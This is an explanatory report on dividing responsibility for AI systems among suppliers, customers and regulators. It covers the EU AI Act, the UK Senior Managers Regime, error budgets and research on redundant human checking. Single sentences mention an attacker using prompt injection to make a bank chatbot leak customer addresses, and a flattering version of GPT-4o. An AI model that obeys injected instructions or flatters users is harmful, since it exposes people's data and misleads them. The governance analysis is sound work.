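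Some evidence suggests that companies use the alliance's matrix. The alliance's public registry includes self-assessments from small suppliers, such as the one for an Australian product in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Critical AI SaaS on Google Cloud* (2026). Microsoft and Zendesk were the first to reach the higher Level 2, according to ThreatCluster's *Cloud Security Alliance Launches STAR for AI Level 2 Certification*, an automated news summary. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* explains that when the level launched in November 2025, a company needed a certificate for its AI management system, a completed questionnaire and a score from a tool that rated the company's answers. The registry began to recognise a separate certificate for AI agents in July 2026, according to Lagonsin's *Cloud Security Alliance adds AIUC-1 to STAR Registry* (2026).

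These listings show that suppliers consider the matrix worth their time, perhaps because customers ask about it, but they are not evidence that customers carry out their share of the controls or that responsibilities are clearer after an incident.

Evidence for the coalition's newer framework is weaker. *CoSAI Wizards* offers six free assessment tools, but they are on the personal site of Bill Stout, one of the framework's editors, and the coalition has not endorsed them. Chuvala's mapping is also unofficial, and Chuvala sells advice on the subject. The mapping gets the coalition's scale of human interventions wrong. The coalition's scale runs from 1, gentle guidance, to 5, an emergency shutdown. Chuvala's version is nearly the opposite, running from 1, where a person approves every action, to 5, where a person only audits afterwards. If two companies used these versions in one contract,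 "level 5" could mean either shutting the agent down or letting it act and auditing it later.

### When the customer cannot look inside

A small customer may have to answer for a model it cannot fully inspect. The coalition's framework makes the customer responsible for evaluating a model it uses on a platform. The customer can test the model's answers, but usually cannot examine its training data or find out why it gave a particular answer. The supplier's documents help, but the customer may be unable to verify them.

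The contract may also leave the customer with most of the loss. Suppose a ten-person accounting firm pays $200 a month for an AI assistant, under standard terms that limit the supplier's liability to a year's fees, or $2,400. The supplier makes a mistake that exposes the firm's client records, and the firm spends $50,000 on legal advice and contacting its clients. Even if the contract names the supplier as accountable for security, the firm can recover only $2,400 and has to bear the other $47,600.

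Standard frameworks could reduce this imbalance. The accounting firm cannot afford to audit a large supplier, but it can read an audit the supplier commissioned to satisfy bigger customers. This helps only if the audit covers the service the firm actually buys and is detailed enough to reveal a problem.

The firm also has some power that does not depend on the supplier. It can test the assistant on past cases with known right answers, and again after each update. It can keep a way of working without the assistant, so that switching it off is a realistic choice. It can also limit the data it sends. Chuvala reports that companies often submit entire customer records when the model needs only one field. If the accountants want help wording a letter, they can remove the client's name and tax number first.

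## What do laws and regulators require organisations to assign?

The accounting firm can decide for itself how much data to send its supplier, but laws and regulators require organisations to assign some responsibilities whether they want to or not. Certain rules require only a written record of who is responsible. Others also require that the people named can act, which is the only way to prevent nominal responsibility. The main rules compare as follows:

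| Rule | Does it require a name? | Does it require real authority? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 17, for makers of high-risk systems | Yes, for managers and staff | Not explicitly | Often the maker itself, then national authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 26, for users of high-risk systems | Yes, for the people who oversee the system | Yes | National authorities |
| EU code of practice, for makers of the most capable models | Yes, for committees, executives and teams | Partly: it requires resources | The European Commission |
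| UK Senior Managers Regime, for financial firms | Yes, for individuals | In effect, because managers must take reasonable steps | Two financial regulators |
| NIST's framework (voluntary) | Yes, for roles | Partly | Nobody |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (voluntary) | Yes, for roles | Yes, on paper | Auditors, if the organisation seeks a certificate |

### What the maker of a system must write down

Most of the duties in the EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, concern "high-risk" systems. These include software that screens job applicants or assesses whether people are creditworthy. The **provider** develops such a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The **deployer** uses the system under its own authority. If a bank buys its loan model from a vendor, the vendor is the provider and the bank is the deployer. A bank that builds the model for its own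 use is both.

*Article 17*, as published by the European Commission, requires a provider to have a quality management system made up of written policies and procedures. These must cover 12 matters, including design, testing, data management and the reporting of serious incidents. The system must also include a 13th item, an "accountability framework" that sets out what managers and other staff are responsible for in each of the other 12. This framework is effectively a responsibility map with 12 rows. Article 17 doesn't explicitly require that these people have the authority to carry out their responsibilities.

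Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, published an example of such a framework in its *Quality management system guideline*. The example suggests a lawyer for the compliance strategy, a quality manager for incident reports, and the chief data officer or the system's owner for both data and risk. Its table has a single column for the "proposed responsible entity", so it does not show whether the quality manager writes the incident report, answers for it or can withdraw the system after an incident. The guideline describes the framework as covering "responsibilities and authorizations", but the table leaves out the authorisations. The table also conflicts with the accompanying text, which suggests someone like a chief risk officer for risk.

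AESIA advises companies of any size to have each system tested by people who did not design or develop it. This could be difficult at a company with three engineers. Article 17 lets smaller providers adopt simpler arrangements, provided they still protect people to the level the Act requires.

Unlike other providers, a bank or other financial institution that provides its own AI system satisfies most of Article 17, including the accountability framework, by following the EU's existing governance rules for financial firms. It must still meet the Act's requirements on risk management, monitoring after release and incident reporting. Relying on existing rules avoids duplicate paperwork, but a general governance document may not cover who can retrain a loan model.

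A provider can also follow EN 18286, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls the first European standard in support of the Act. It became a "harmonised" standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Authorities therefore presume that a company following it complies with the requirements it covers. According to the German engineering association VDE, an earlier draft required companies to assign responsibility to top management and define roles throughout the organisation.

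Outside checks are less common than these requirements might suggest. The European Commission's *Annex VII* describes a procedure in which an independent body examines the provider's quality management system and then monitors it. But providers of software for hiring or credit scoring can normally assess themselves. National authorities can inspect them later, and can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover for breaching its duties as a provider or deployer.

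None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The duties for the listed uses were originally due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law postponed both dates. That law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. One reason for the delay was that the standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that all of them except the one on quality management are still under development.

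### Giving the overseer authority

The deployer's duties come closer to requiring that overseers have real power. *Article 26*, in the European Commission's copy, requires a deployer to assign human oversight to "natural persons", not a department or software, who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

Competence and training correspond to skill, one of the five parts of power that an assessor can test. "Support" is vague, but could reasonably include information, working access and enough time. A bank that named its credit officer as overseer but let the officer's password expire would have trouble showing that it had complied. The Act separately requires the provider to design the system so that the overseer can interrupt it, for example with a stop button.

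Many companies seem likely to name someone to oversee an AI system and go no further. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes teams that point to an organisational chart and assume it proves oversight. A chart shows who reports to whom, but not whether anyone on it has the training or time to question the software.

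Article 26 also requires a deployer to suspend a system when it has reason to think that using it, even as instructed, may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then tell the supplier and the authorities without undue delay. The deployer can choose who decides to suspend the system, so its responsibility map should record that choice. If only the vendor can switch off the loan model, the bank can still suspend its use by not sending it applications, as long as staff know how to handle them by hand.

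Two of the deployer's duties depend on how much control it has. It must ensure that input data is relevant and representative to the extent that it controls that data, and it must keep any system logs under its control for at least six months. These limits would protect the bank's loan reviewers from answering for records that only the credit bureau can correct. But they also let a deployer reduce its duties by leaving control with its supplier.

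### When a customer becomes the provider

A company can acquire a provider's duties without intending to. Under *Article 25*, in the European Commission's copy of the amended Act, this happens to a customer, distributor or other third party that does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system
- makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system
- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

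Under the AI Act, a modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it when first assessing the system and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the system's purpose. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives an example involving a retailer. The paper comes from CERRE, a research centre that had support or input on this project from members including Apple and Microsoft.

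1. The retailer buys software that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The vendor has assessed it for that purpose.
2. The retailer's HR department starts using it to evaluate existing employees for promotion. It adds performance reviews and attendance records, a kind of data on which the vendor neither trained nor tested the model.
3. HR also adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos and recommends whether they suit the job.
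4. The vendor's assessment did not anticipate these changes, so together they are likely to be a substantial modification.
5. The retailer becomes the provider of the modified system and has to assess it again.

The duties move as follows:

| Duty | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management, including the accountability framework | Vendor | Retailer |
| Assessing whether the system meets the Act's requirements | Vendor | Retailer, for the modified system |
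| Assigning people to oversee the system in use | Retailer | Retailer |
| Helping the new provider to comply | Nobody, as there is no new provider | Vendor |

The vendor remains the provider of the original product for its other customers. It must give the retailer technical documents, tell it about known limitations and ways the system fails, and give it access for purposes such as testing. These duties, which the 2026 amendments spelled out, entitle the retailer to extensive information but give it no clear right to have the vendor's underlying model retrained.

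The retailer therefore becomes answerable for more than it has the power to change. Holding it answerable is fair when the harm comes from its own changes, because it chose them and can undo them. This is harder to defend when a fault was always in the vendor's model but appeared only with the new data. It would be sensible for the retailer to agree in its contract who must correct such a fault before HR changes anything.

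Smaller changes are harder to classify. HR might extend the software to every job the retailer advertises, retrain it each year on recent applications, or lower the cut-off score on the vendor's settings page. Schnurr considers it unclear whether any of these changes would be substantial. An HR employee could conceivably make the retailer a provider by changing a setting. A useful responsibility map would therefore record who may change the settings and who has to check the legal effect first.

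The vendor has some control over which changes make a customer a provider. The more possible changes its first assessment covers, the more customers can make without becoming providers, and the fewer reassessments they will have to carry out. Schnurr also suggests that regulators consider changes to the human side of a system, such as new oversight arrangements or a transfer of control between provider and deployer. A change in who is responsible for what could then be part of what makes a modification substantial.

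The third way of becoming a provider requires no technical change. Suppose a company connects a general-purpose chatbot to a tool that ranks CVs. The chatbot was not a high-risk system, but ranking job applicants is a high-risk use, so the company becomes the provider. The chatbot's maker would not have to hand over documents under the rule that helps the retailer if it had clearly specified that customers must not turn the chatbot into a high-risk system. Another paragraph of Article 25 requires providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers to agree in writing on the information and access they will share. It is not obvious how the two paragraphs apply together here, and a small company may have little chance of getting such an agreement from a large supplier.

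Schnurr finds two situations that the rules handle poorly. In one, a hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors. The first estimates the risk of surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to warn nurses that a patient is deteriorating. If the first system's vendor releases a planned update that makes its estimates more accurate, the warnings may become less reliable, even though nobody has changed the warning system and no single system has undergone a substantial modification. In the other, an AI agent starts doing high-risk work that no one deliberately gave it, so it is hard to identify who changed its purpose.

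A different test applies to general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that a company that modifies one becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) puts the threshold at roughly a third of the original model's training compute. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less, so the bank's developer would rarely become the provider of the language model it had fine-tuned, though it could still be the provider of the loan system built on that model.

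Official guidance on these questions is incomplete. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) appeared in May, more than three months after the original deadline. The lawyers Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) note in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that the draft covers only which systems are high-risk and leaves the resulting obligations for later. According to Schnurr, the guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the supply chain had not yet been published in June. The Commission's AI Office may publish voluntary contract terms, which would help customers too small to negotiate their own.

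### Who manages the risks of the most capable models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models that could pose "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms such as helping people make biological weapons. Developers of these models can show that they comply by using the *Code of Practice* (2025), which independent experts drafted for the Commission. The code's eighth commitment requires developers to allocate four responsibilities. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which discusses how to interpret this commitment, focuses on the allocation because that part most needs clarification.

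The code describes one allocation that it presumes to be adequate. The table compares it with version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's published policy on severe risks, which dates from April 2025, three months before the final code:

| Responsibility | Suggested holder in the code | Closest equivalent at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Oversight:** supervising how the company manages risk | A committee of the board | The board's Safety and Security Committee |
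| **Ownership:** managing the risks and responding to serious incidents | Executives who run activities such as research or product development | The chief executive or a delegate |
| **Support and monitoring:** helping with this work and checking how it is going | An executive who does not run those activities, such as a chief risk officer | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders |
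| **Assurance:** telling the board whether the arrangements are adequate | Internal auditors or outside assessors | Outside tests, when OpenAI thinks a release warrants them and they are feasible |

The code assigns ownership of a risk to the people whose decisions create it. A head of research who can delay a training run has more power over the outcome than a compliance officer who reads about the run afterwards. But the head of research may be under pressure to finish the run, so the code assigns monitoring to someone else.

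Under OpenAI's framework, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision on a release and accepts any remaining risk, and the board can reverse that decision. The Safety Advisory Group has a formal route to the people who decide, but it can only make recommendations, which leadership can reject. The framework would probably not have helped the testers who had doubts about the flattering version of GPT-4o, because it covers severe harms in areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

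The code requires the company to give those responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, but it does not require any independent person to have a veto. Including computing power is sensible because a safety team may have full authority to test a model for dangerous abilities but be unable to do so while every chip is in use training the next model.

Following the code is voluntary, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, and a developer can show that it complies with the Act in other ways. The rules for these models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, for example by demanding information or access to a model. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Such questions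 could reveal whether the person formally responsible for a risk was the one who made the decision.

### Britain's named bankers

The EU's rules mainly hold companies answerable. In British finance, regulators can also hold individual managers answerable, under a regime that began with banks in March 2016 and later spread to insurers and most other financial firms. Lawmakers introduced it after the financial crisis, when senior bankers often escaped punishment because decisions had passed through so many committees that no individual seemed responsible for them.

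Under the **Senior Managers Regime**, each senior manager has a **statement of responsibilities**, which sets out what that person answers for. Banks and other larger firms must also keep a **management responsibilities map**. It shows the whole firm's reporting lines and how responsibilities are divided among its managers, so that the firm and its regulators can look for gaps. The regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), must approve senior managers before they take up their roles.

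If a firm breaks a rule, the regulator can penalise the manager in charge of the area concerned, but it must show that the manager failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. The regime therefore indirectly tests whether the manager had real power, because a manager who could not have prevented the breach has a defence. It also gives managers who lack the budget or authority for a duty a strong reason to object before accepting it.

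A case at the British bank TSB shows how this works when a supplier does the job. In April 2018, TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer platform built by Sabis, a technology company owned by the same Spanish group. The platform failed, and many of the bank's 5.2 million customers had trouble using their accounts. The regulators fined TSB £48.65 million in December 2022. Four months later, the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised Sabis adequately, including by checking properly whether Sabis was ready.

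Sabis built the platform, but Abarca could have asked for better evidence before the move. A responsibility map that listed only Sabis's job of building the platform would have left out the task that the PRA fined Abarca for not doing properly.

When the PRA evaluated the regime in December 2020, about 95% of the firms it surveyed thought it had improved how individuals behaved. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the firms were answering the regulator that supervises them and the survey could not compare them with similar firms outside the regime. The number of penalties is also a poor measure. Fines like Abarca's are rare, which could mean that managers have become more careful or that regulators find these cases hard to prove.

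The regime also produces a lot of paperwork. In July 2025, the Treasury and both regulators proposed simplifying the regime, and the government aimed to halve the burden on firms. One proposal would give firms up to six months to send regulators updated statements of responsibilities. Firms would save effort when several roles change in quick succession, but an investigator could read a statement that no longer matched the manager's job. Firms would need to keep their own records current.

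### Who answers for AI at a British bank

No senior manager role covers AI specifically. Most respondents to a consultation that the Bank of England and the FCA summarised in October 2023 opposed creating a separate responsibility for it. Their position has some merit, because banks use AI in lending, fraud detection and customer service, and the executives who run them are better placed to change how those areas work. AI usually falls under the executive in charge of technology, the chief risk officer or the head of the business that uses it, and each may assume that one of the others is responsible. Since May 2024, the PRA has expected larger banks that use their own models to calculate capital requirements to give a senior manager overall responsibility for managing model risk, including the risk from AI models.

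A 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA found that 84% of firms had someone accountable for their approach to AI. But only 34% reported a complete understanding of the AI they used, while 46% reported a partial one, often because they had bought the AI from others. Many of these accountable people must therefore lack some of the information they need. In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee urged the FCA to explain by the end of the year what it expected of senior managers when AI harms customers.

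Data protection law adds further duties. According to *Organisational roles and functions for explaining AI*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, an organisation that buys an AI system remains primarily responsible for being able to explain the system's decisions. The guidance divides this work among a product manager, the developers, the staff who use the output, the compliance team and senior management. It advises buyers to make sure their staff get enough training from the vendor to explain decisions accurately. Such training would have helped the American bank employees who had to tell customers about refusals they could not explain, but would not have let them change a decision.

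### Voluntary standards and a proposal for public maps

Organisations outside these laws can adopt similar rules voluntarily. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US standards agency NIST published in 2023, recommends that an organisation document who is responsible for managing AI risks and that its executives take responsibility for decisions about them. It also recommends assigning responsibility for switching off a system that behaves in unintended ways and having a working means of doing so, which is better than only naming someone. NIST does not check whether organisations follow the advice.

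ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI that also dates from 2023, requires top management to assign both responsibilities and authorities, and to tell the people concerned. It includes a control for dividing responsibilities between the organisation and its suppliers, partners and customers, much like the industry matrices. An organisation can pay an independent auditor to certify that it meets the standard. The certificate is better evidence that people can use their authority if the auditor watched someone stop a system than if the auditor only read the list of roles.

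These maps are usually internal documents that outsiders cannot see. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), a United Nations University report, recommends requiring responsibility maps for AI systems that seek recognition as digital public goods. Digital public goods are open software, data and other resources that meet a standard for serving the public. The report also recommends requiring ways for people to seek redress at each stage of the supply chain. The proposal is still hypothetical, because no AI system has yet gained this recognition.

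The case for such maps is strong because people who download open software may have no contract with its makers. The EU's requirement for a written agreement between suppliers and providers also exempts free and open-source components, other than general-purpose models. If a health ministry adapted an open model to screen patients, a public map could show who maintains the model, who accepts fault reports and which tasks the ministry must do itself. The Digital Public Goods Alliance could check that the map existed before certifying the system as a digital public good.

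However, the developer cannot recall every copy of an open model, and may not know that the ministry has one. The developer could answer for correcting the public version and announcing the correction, but only the ministry could install the corrected version or stop using the old one. Patients would therefore need a second map, from the ministry, that gives a name and a telephone number.

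## Can several parties be responsible for one goal?

The health ministry and the developer of its open model share the goal of screening patients safely. If the model misses a disease, each can blame the other, because the developer built the model and the ministry used it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this kind of difficulty the "problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). When many officials contribute to a decision in different ways, it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for it.

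Thompson rejected two common answers, that the person at the top is responsible and that the whole group is. He preferred to judge each person by whether they helped cause the outcome, and whether they acted freely and knew what they were doing.

*Designing Responsibility* (Thompson 2017) uses these tests to examine the excuses people make in organisations. One is "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." This is often true, because organisations can usually replace an employee. But if it excuses the first person, it also excuses the replacement, and so on until nobody is responsible. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if the outcome would have depended on it had nobody else been ready to do the same. Ignorance is another common excuse. An oil executive may not have known that a particular crew would skip a safety procedure, but should have known that crews under pressure to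 finish quickly often take risks.

Describing the outcome narrowly also helps. It may be impossible to find the person who caused "the environmental harm from the Gulf oil spill", but it may be easier to find out who neglected the usual precautions when drilling the well. A responsibility map divides an outcome into rows for much the same reason.

Even so, an organisation can do far more harm than its members together deserve blame for. Thompson thinks blaming only the organisation does not solve this, because it treats all the members as equally guilty or equally innocent. Thompson criticises the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 for refusing to judge individuals. One of its co-chairs later explained that a list of culprits would have "blown the commission apart". Thompson finds the refusal understandable but thinks it made the report less useful to later officials.

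Philosophers disagree about how serious the problem is. Philip Pettit described a "problem of no hands", in which a group is morally responsible for something but none of its members is. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) replied that such conclusions are "too quick" and result mainly from the method philosophers use to analyse the cases.

Thompson's practical proposal could work whoever is right. An organisation names overseers in advance to monitor how it divides its work and either change the arrangement or recommend changes. If they neglect this, everyone knows whom to blame, even for a disaster that many people caused. The overseers need to be independent and well informed, which is difficult because the best information often comes from friends inside the organisation. Thompson also admits that it is ironic to address the problem of many hands by involving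 more people.

### Three ways to share a responsibility

Sommerville distinguishes three forms of sharing, which differ in who settles the division:

| Form | Example | Who settles the division |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | Three people produce a newsletter | The three people, who can change it as they go |
| Divided | A junior doctor treats patients at night but hands over the hardest cases to a senior doctor | An outside authority makes the rule, and the doctors interpret it |
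| Delegated | An admissions officer lets a secretary decide routine applications but decides unusual ones personally | The admissions officer, who also judges the secretary's work |

People share work more often than they share the blame for it. An admissions officer still answers for a secretary's decisions, but everyone on a newsletter team may take the blame for a bad issue.

Divided responsibility works only if somebody notices when a case should pass to someone else. An admissions secretary can easily see that an applicant has unusual qualifications, but a junior doctor may not realise that a patient needs more expert care, and the senior doctor will not know unless the junior one calls. A bank that lets a model decide the clear loan applications and sends the doubtful ones to a reviewer has the same problem, because the model may give a wrong answer with high confidence. The bank's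 responsibility map should therefore record who or what decides which cases are doubtful.

Sharing responsibility for a goal is harder between organisations. The newsletter team can reassign the layout in a short conversation, but two companies may have to renegotiate a contract. Sommerville notes that such contracts are often vague about shared responsibilities and that the companies may have to go to court to clarify them. Companies usually go to court only after something has gone wrong.

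### When every team succeeds and the goal fails

Dividing a goal between teams can fail even when each team does what its manager asked. Suppose a bank sets a goal of wrongly refusing at most 1% of eligible loan applicants. A data team assembles each applicant's records, a model team runs the software that scores them, and a review team checks the documents of applicants the model accepts. A mistake by any team leads to a wrongful refusal. If each team keeps its error rate to 0.9%, and a mistake by one team does not affect the chance of a mistake by another, the bank will wrongly refuse about 2.7% of eligible applicants.

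An eligible applicant gets the loan only if all three teams are right. The chance of this is 0.991 × 0.991 × 0.991, or about 97.3%, so the rate of wrongful refusals is:

1 − 0.991³ ≈ 2.7%

Out of 10,000 eligible applicants, the bank wrongly refuses about 268, although its goal was to refuse no more than 100. Each of the three teams can truthfully report an error rate below 1%.

The bank's mistake was to let each team use up almost the whole allowance. An **error budget** avoids this by dividing the allowance between them. With equal shares, each team could make errors in about 0.33% of cases. If accurate records are the hardest part, the data team could instead have 0.6% and the others 0.2% each. As long as the shares add up to no more than 1%, the total error rate cannot exceed 1%, even if the errors are not independent, because the total is highest when every error affects a different applicant.

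Budgets do not settle every dispute. If the data team records an unusual job title correctly and the model misreads it, each team may say the error belongs to the other. Some errors may also fall outside every budget. For instance, the bank's website might reject applicants with foreign phone numbers before the data team sees their applications.

A second remedy is to have **one owner of the whole goal**, who measures the final result. The owner could ask experts to re-examine a random sample of refusals, including those by the website. But the owner must be able to change the budgets and make the teams correct their errors, or they will be responsible in name only.

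With **joint answerability**, the heads of all three teams answer for the 1% target. Even when its own error rate is low, the data team then has a reason to warn the model team about odd records. Joint answerability can be unfair to a team that does excellent work while the other two are careless, and each team may wait for the others to improve. It suits small teams that can see and influence each other's work. For the bank, an owner with error budgets is probably a better start, because adding up the errors was nobody's job.

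### Should there be exactly one answerable party?

The main arguments for RACI's rule of one accountable party per task are clarity and speed. A customer or regulator knows whom to ask for an explanation, and one person can suspend a faulty model without first getting several others to agree.

When a team shares responsibility for a task, each member may assume that another will do it. Psychologists call this the bystander effect. It can happen at Meta when programmers ask a whole team to review a change to the code because they don't know who would be best. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023) describes an experiment in which Meta also assigned an individual, picked at random from the three reviewers its software recommended most highly. The paper reports that this effectively minimised the bystander effect, and Meta adopted the practice for every change that had only a team assigned.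 One developer worried that the practice would take time away from other reviews.

This is good evidence for naming one party to do the work, but weaker evidence for naming one party to answer for it. The reviewers' job was to read the code, and the experiment did not test who should answer for any failure the code caused. A matrix with one A in every row could still leave the work to a whole team.

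One argument against the rule is that the single answerable party may become a scapegoat, as could happen to the clinician with the prediction tool, while others who contributed to the harm have little reason to improve. Another is that there may be no single party with enough power to achieve the goal, as with the bank's credit officer and the vendor of its loan model. British regulators avoided the choice in the TSB case by fining both the bank and a manager.

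In the prompt injection case, an attacker tricks a bank's chatbot into revealing customers' addresses. The Coalition for Secure AI's rule allows only one accountable party per activity, yet four parties answer for the leak. This is consistent with the rule because each party answers for a different safeguard. It is also reasonable, because the others' failures do not excuse a party that neglected its own safeguard.

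But someone still has to answer to the customers for the whole leak. The bank is the obvious choice, and it can then demand explanations from its suppliers, and compensation if its contracts allow it. The rule of naming exactly one party therefore works well for individual tasks and for dealing with the people harmed, but badly if it means that only one party can be answerable for the harm.

### When a second checker helps

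The chatbot's safeguards overlap, since any of them could prevent the leak. Organisations often overlap human checks on purpose, so that any one of them could prevent a failure. This differs from the accidental duplication that Sommerville lists as a weakness, because the organisation wants both people to do the job.

Suppose one careful reviewer misses 10% of a loan model's faulty decisions. If a second reviewer is equally careful and their misses are independent, together they miss only 1%:

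0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01

But each may relax because the other is there. If each misses 35%, together they miss more than the one careful reviewer did:

0.35 × 0.35 = 0.1225, or 12.25%

The break-even miss rate is the square root of 0.10, or about 31.6%. Each reviewer can therefore become about three times as likely to miss a fault before the bank would do better with one careful reviewer.

These figures assume that the two reviewers' misses are independent, but both may find the same cases hard. *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability* (Paté‐Cornell, Dillon and Guikema, 2004) points out that backup components rarely fail independently, for example because the same external loads act on both. Two reviewers who read the same misleading AI summary could easily miss the same faults, and if they always did, the second reviewer would add nothing. The paper still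 finds that a backup generally makes failure less likely, though by less than people expect.

### Sagan's guards

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that backups can make a system less safe. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan warned that more guards could make the facilities less secure.

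Sagan described three ways this could happen. In a **common-mode error**, one fault disables everything. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) gives the example of an aircraft, where extra engines make it less likely that all of them will stop but more likely that one will catch fire and destroy the plane. Similarly, each added guard is another person who could secretly be working for terrorists. **Social shirking** means doing less because others are there to do the job. **Overcompensation** means taking greater risks because the backups make people feel safe.

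Sagan illustrated shirking with a simple model. One guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's individual effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the conclusion depends heavily on this assumption. If each new guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95, the chance that at least one guard succeeds changes as follows:

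| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Even in Sagan's version, a second guard helps, but a sixth makes all the guards useless. Bunn finds this implausible because many facilities employ far more than six. He adds that a larger force might make each guard more effective. Guards at some American nuclear plants said they would probably flee an attack because they expected to be hopelessly outgunned, and they might stay if they thought they could win. A larger force can also have two people present whenever one disloyal guard could cause a catastrophe.

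No public data showed which curve was right, so Bunn suggested collecting some from mock attacks. Ghaffarzadegan simulated Sagan's three mechanisms. Common-mode errors made security worse as the guard force grew, and shirking strengthened this effect, but overcompensation alone did not make security worse. Since the simulation was built mostly on Sagan's hypotheses, it can show how more guards might reduce security but not how often they do.

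### How much do people relax?

Laboratory experiments have measured shirking, which psychologists usually call social loafing. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016), 36 people worked in a simulated control room of a chemical plant. For about 48 minutes, they ordered chemicals, changed coolant and compared an automated system's 144 diagnoses with the raw data. Some believed that they shared the checking with a partner and that only the team's result would count.

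People working alone fully checked an average of 112 diagnoses, while those with a partner checked only 85. Together, the pairs covered 125, which was not significantly more in statistical terms than people working alone. The study may have been too small to detect a modest advantage. Because the automation never failed during the session, the study measured people's effort but not their success at finding faults.

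*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two experiments that did measure it. People who shared the checking and expected no individual feedback found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and pairs did no better than one person. In the loan example, a 25% drop would mean each reviewer found 67.5% of faults instead of 90%. The pair would then miss about 10.6%, slightly more than the 10% that one careful reviewer would miss. But when participants expected feedback on their own performance, they checked about as carefully as people working alone, and pairs did better than individuals.

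Pairs did much better in a different kind of task. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) describes experiments that imitated breast cancer screening, in which two radiologists may read the same X-rays. Participants searched 320 blurry images for the letter E, which appeared in one image in ten, and had to ignore the letter F. In the first experiment, 60 people worked either alone or as the first or second member of a pair, and partners could not see each other's marks.

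People in pairs searched as thoroughly as people working alone. Pairs found 70.9% of the targets and individuals found 39.8%. Two people working independently at the individuals' success rate would be expected to find 64.9% between them. But pairs also spent about twice as much time in total and raised an average of 3 false alarms, compared with 1.6 for individuals.

In the second experiment, the second inspectors saw scripted marks presented as their partner's. The marks were correct for the first three-quarters of the images and then stopped, as if a reliable colleague had become tired. Second inspectors spent about 7 seconds on each image, while first inspectors spent about 9. Still, in the last quarter, the combined results of first and second inspectors were much better than those of people working alone.

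Cymek suggests that people may relax more when they have other work to do, as in the control room. The difficulty of the search probably mattered too. In the first experiment, someone working alone missed about 60% of the targets, so each member of a pair could have missed almost 78% before the pair did worse than one person alone. A second person has much less room to relax when the first is already very good.

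The partner could also be a machine. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) studied people who inspected circuit boards after a robot had already done so. According to Cymek's later paper, research on human–robot teams suggests that social loafing may not be limited to teams of people. This matters for any organisation that counts an AI system and a human reviewer as two independent checks.

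### What happens on a hospital ward

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before giving them to a patient. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a review of 13 studies, found insufficient evidence that this works better than a single check. Of the three good-quality studies, one linked double checks to fewer errors, one found no link, and one reported only how often nurses did the checks. Across the studies, nurses double-checked between 52% and 97% of doses.

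A trial with simulated patients was more favourable to double checking. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) found that two nurses detected more errors than one, although many errors still went unnoticed.

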